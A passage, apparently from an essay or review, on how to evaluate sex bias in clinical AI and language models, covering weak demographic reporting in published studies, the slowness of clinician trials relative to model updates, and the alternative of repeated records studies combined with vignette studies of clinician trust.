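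Reporting on sex is even weaker. According to *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, only 122 of 268 studies reported the sex of the people in their data. Few of the 23 studies reviewed in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* addressed fairness or bias.

Good reporting also doesn't correct a poor design. Gallifant and colleagues say their checklist does not measure a study's quality. A trial with 200 patients could satisfy all four guidelines and still have almost no chance of detecting a change in the gap.

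### Whether the trials would be too slow

One objection to trials with clinicians is that developers replace their models within months. Hill and colleagues began recruiting practices in February 2023, ran the intervention in the first half of 2024 and published in October 2026. Their software did not change during the trial. If a hospital waited more than three years for results on a language model, it probably could no longer buy that model.

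One reply is that a trial can test a system that changes. The protocol might require both groups to switch to each new model on the same day, with one group always getting a debiased version that has passed the records study. The trial would then compare a policy of debiasing every model with a policy of using every model as supplied, and its result could still apply after any one version is replaced.

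Changing the model during a trial has drawbacks. Vasey and colleagues report that some researchers consider such changes impermissible in a comparative trial because they make the result hard to interpret, while others accept changes set out in the protocol. Good results from an early version could also hide harm from a later one, so researchers would need to report each version separately, and each result would be based on fewer patients. CONSORT-AI offers limited help because, although it includes an item on whether the version changed during the trial, Liu and colleagues deliberately left out systems that learn continuously.

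A study can also test a general mechanism, such as whether clinicians accept the same advice less often when the patient is a woman. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* used vignettes that were not tied to a particular model or version, although it measured physicians' confidence in the advice rather than their decisions. If a larger study found that clinicians adopt correct advice for 60% of women and 70% of men, a hospital could test each new model on its own records and use those rates to estimate how many more decisions would be correct. For example, a model that gave the right advice for 100 more women would lead to about 60 more correct decisions.

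That estimate assumes that clinicians will treat the next model as they treated the last one. They may come to rely more on better models, or less on all models after a well-publicised failure, so someone would have to repeat the vignette study every few years. That is still much more practical than running a new patient trial for every release. The objection is a strong reason not to spend years studying the outcomes of a single version, but it barely applies to the records study, which a hospital could repeat whenever its supplier changed the model.
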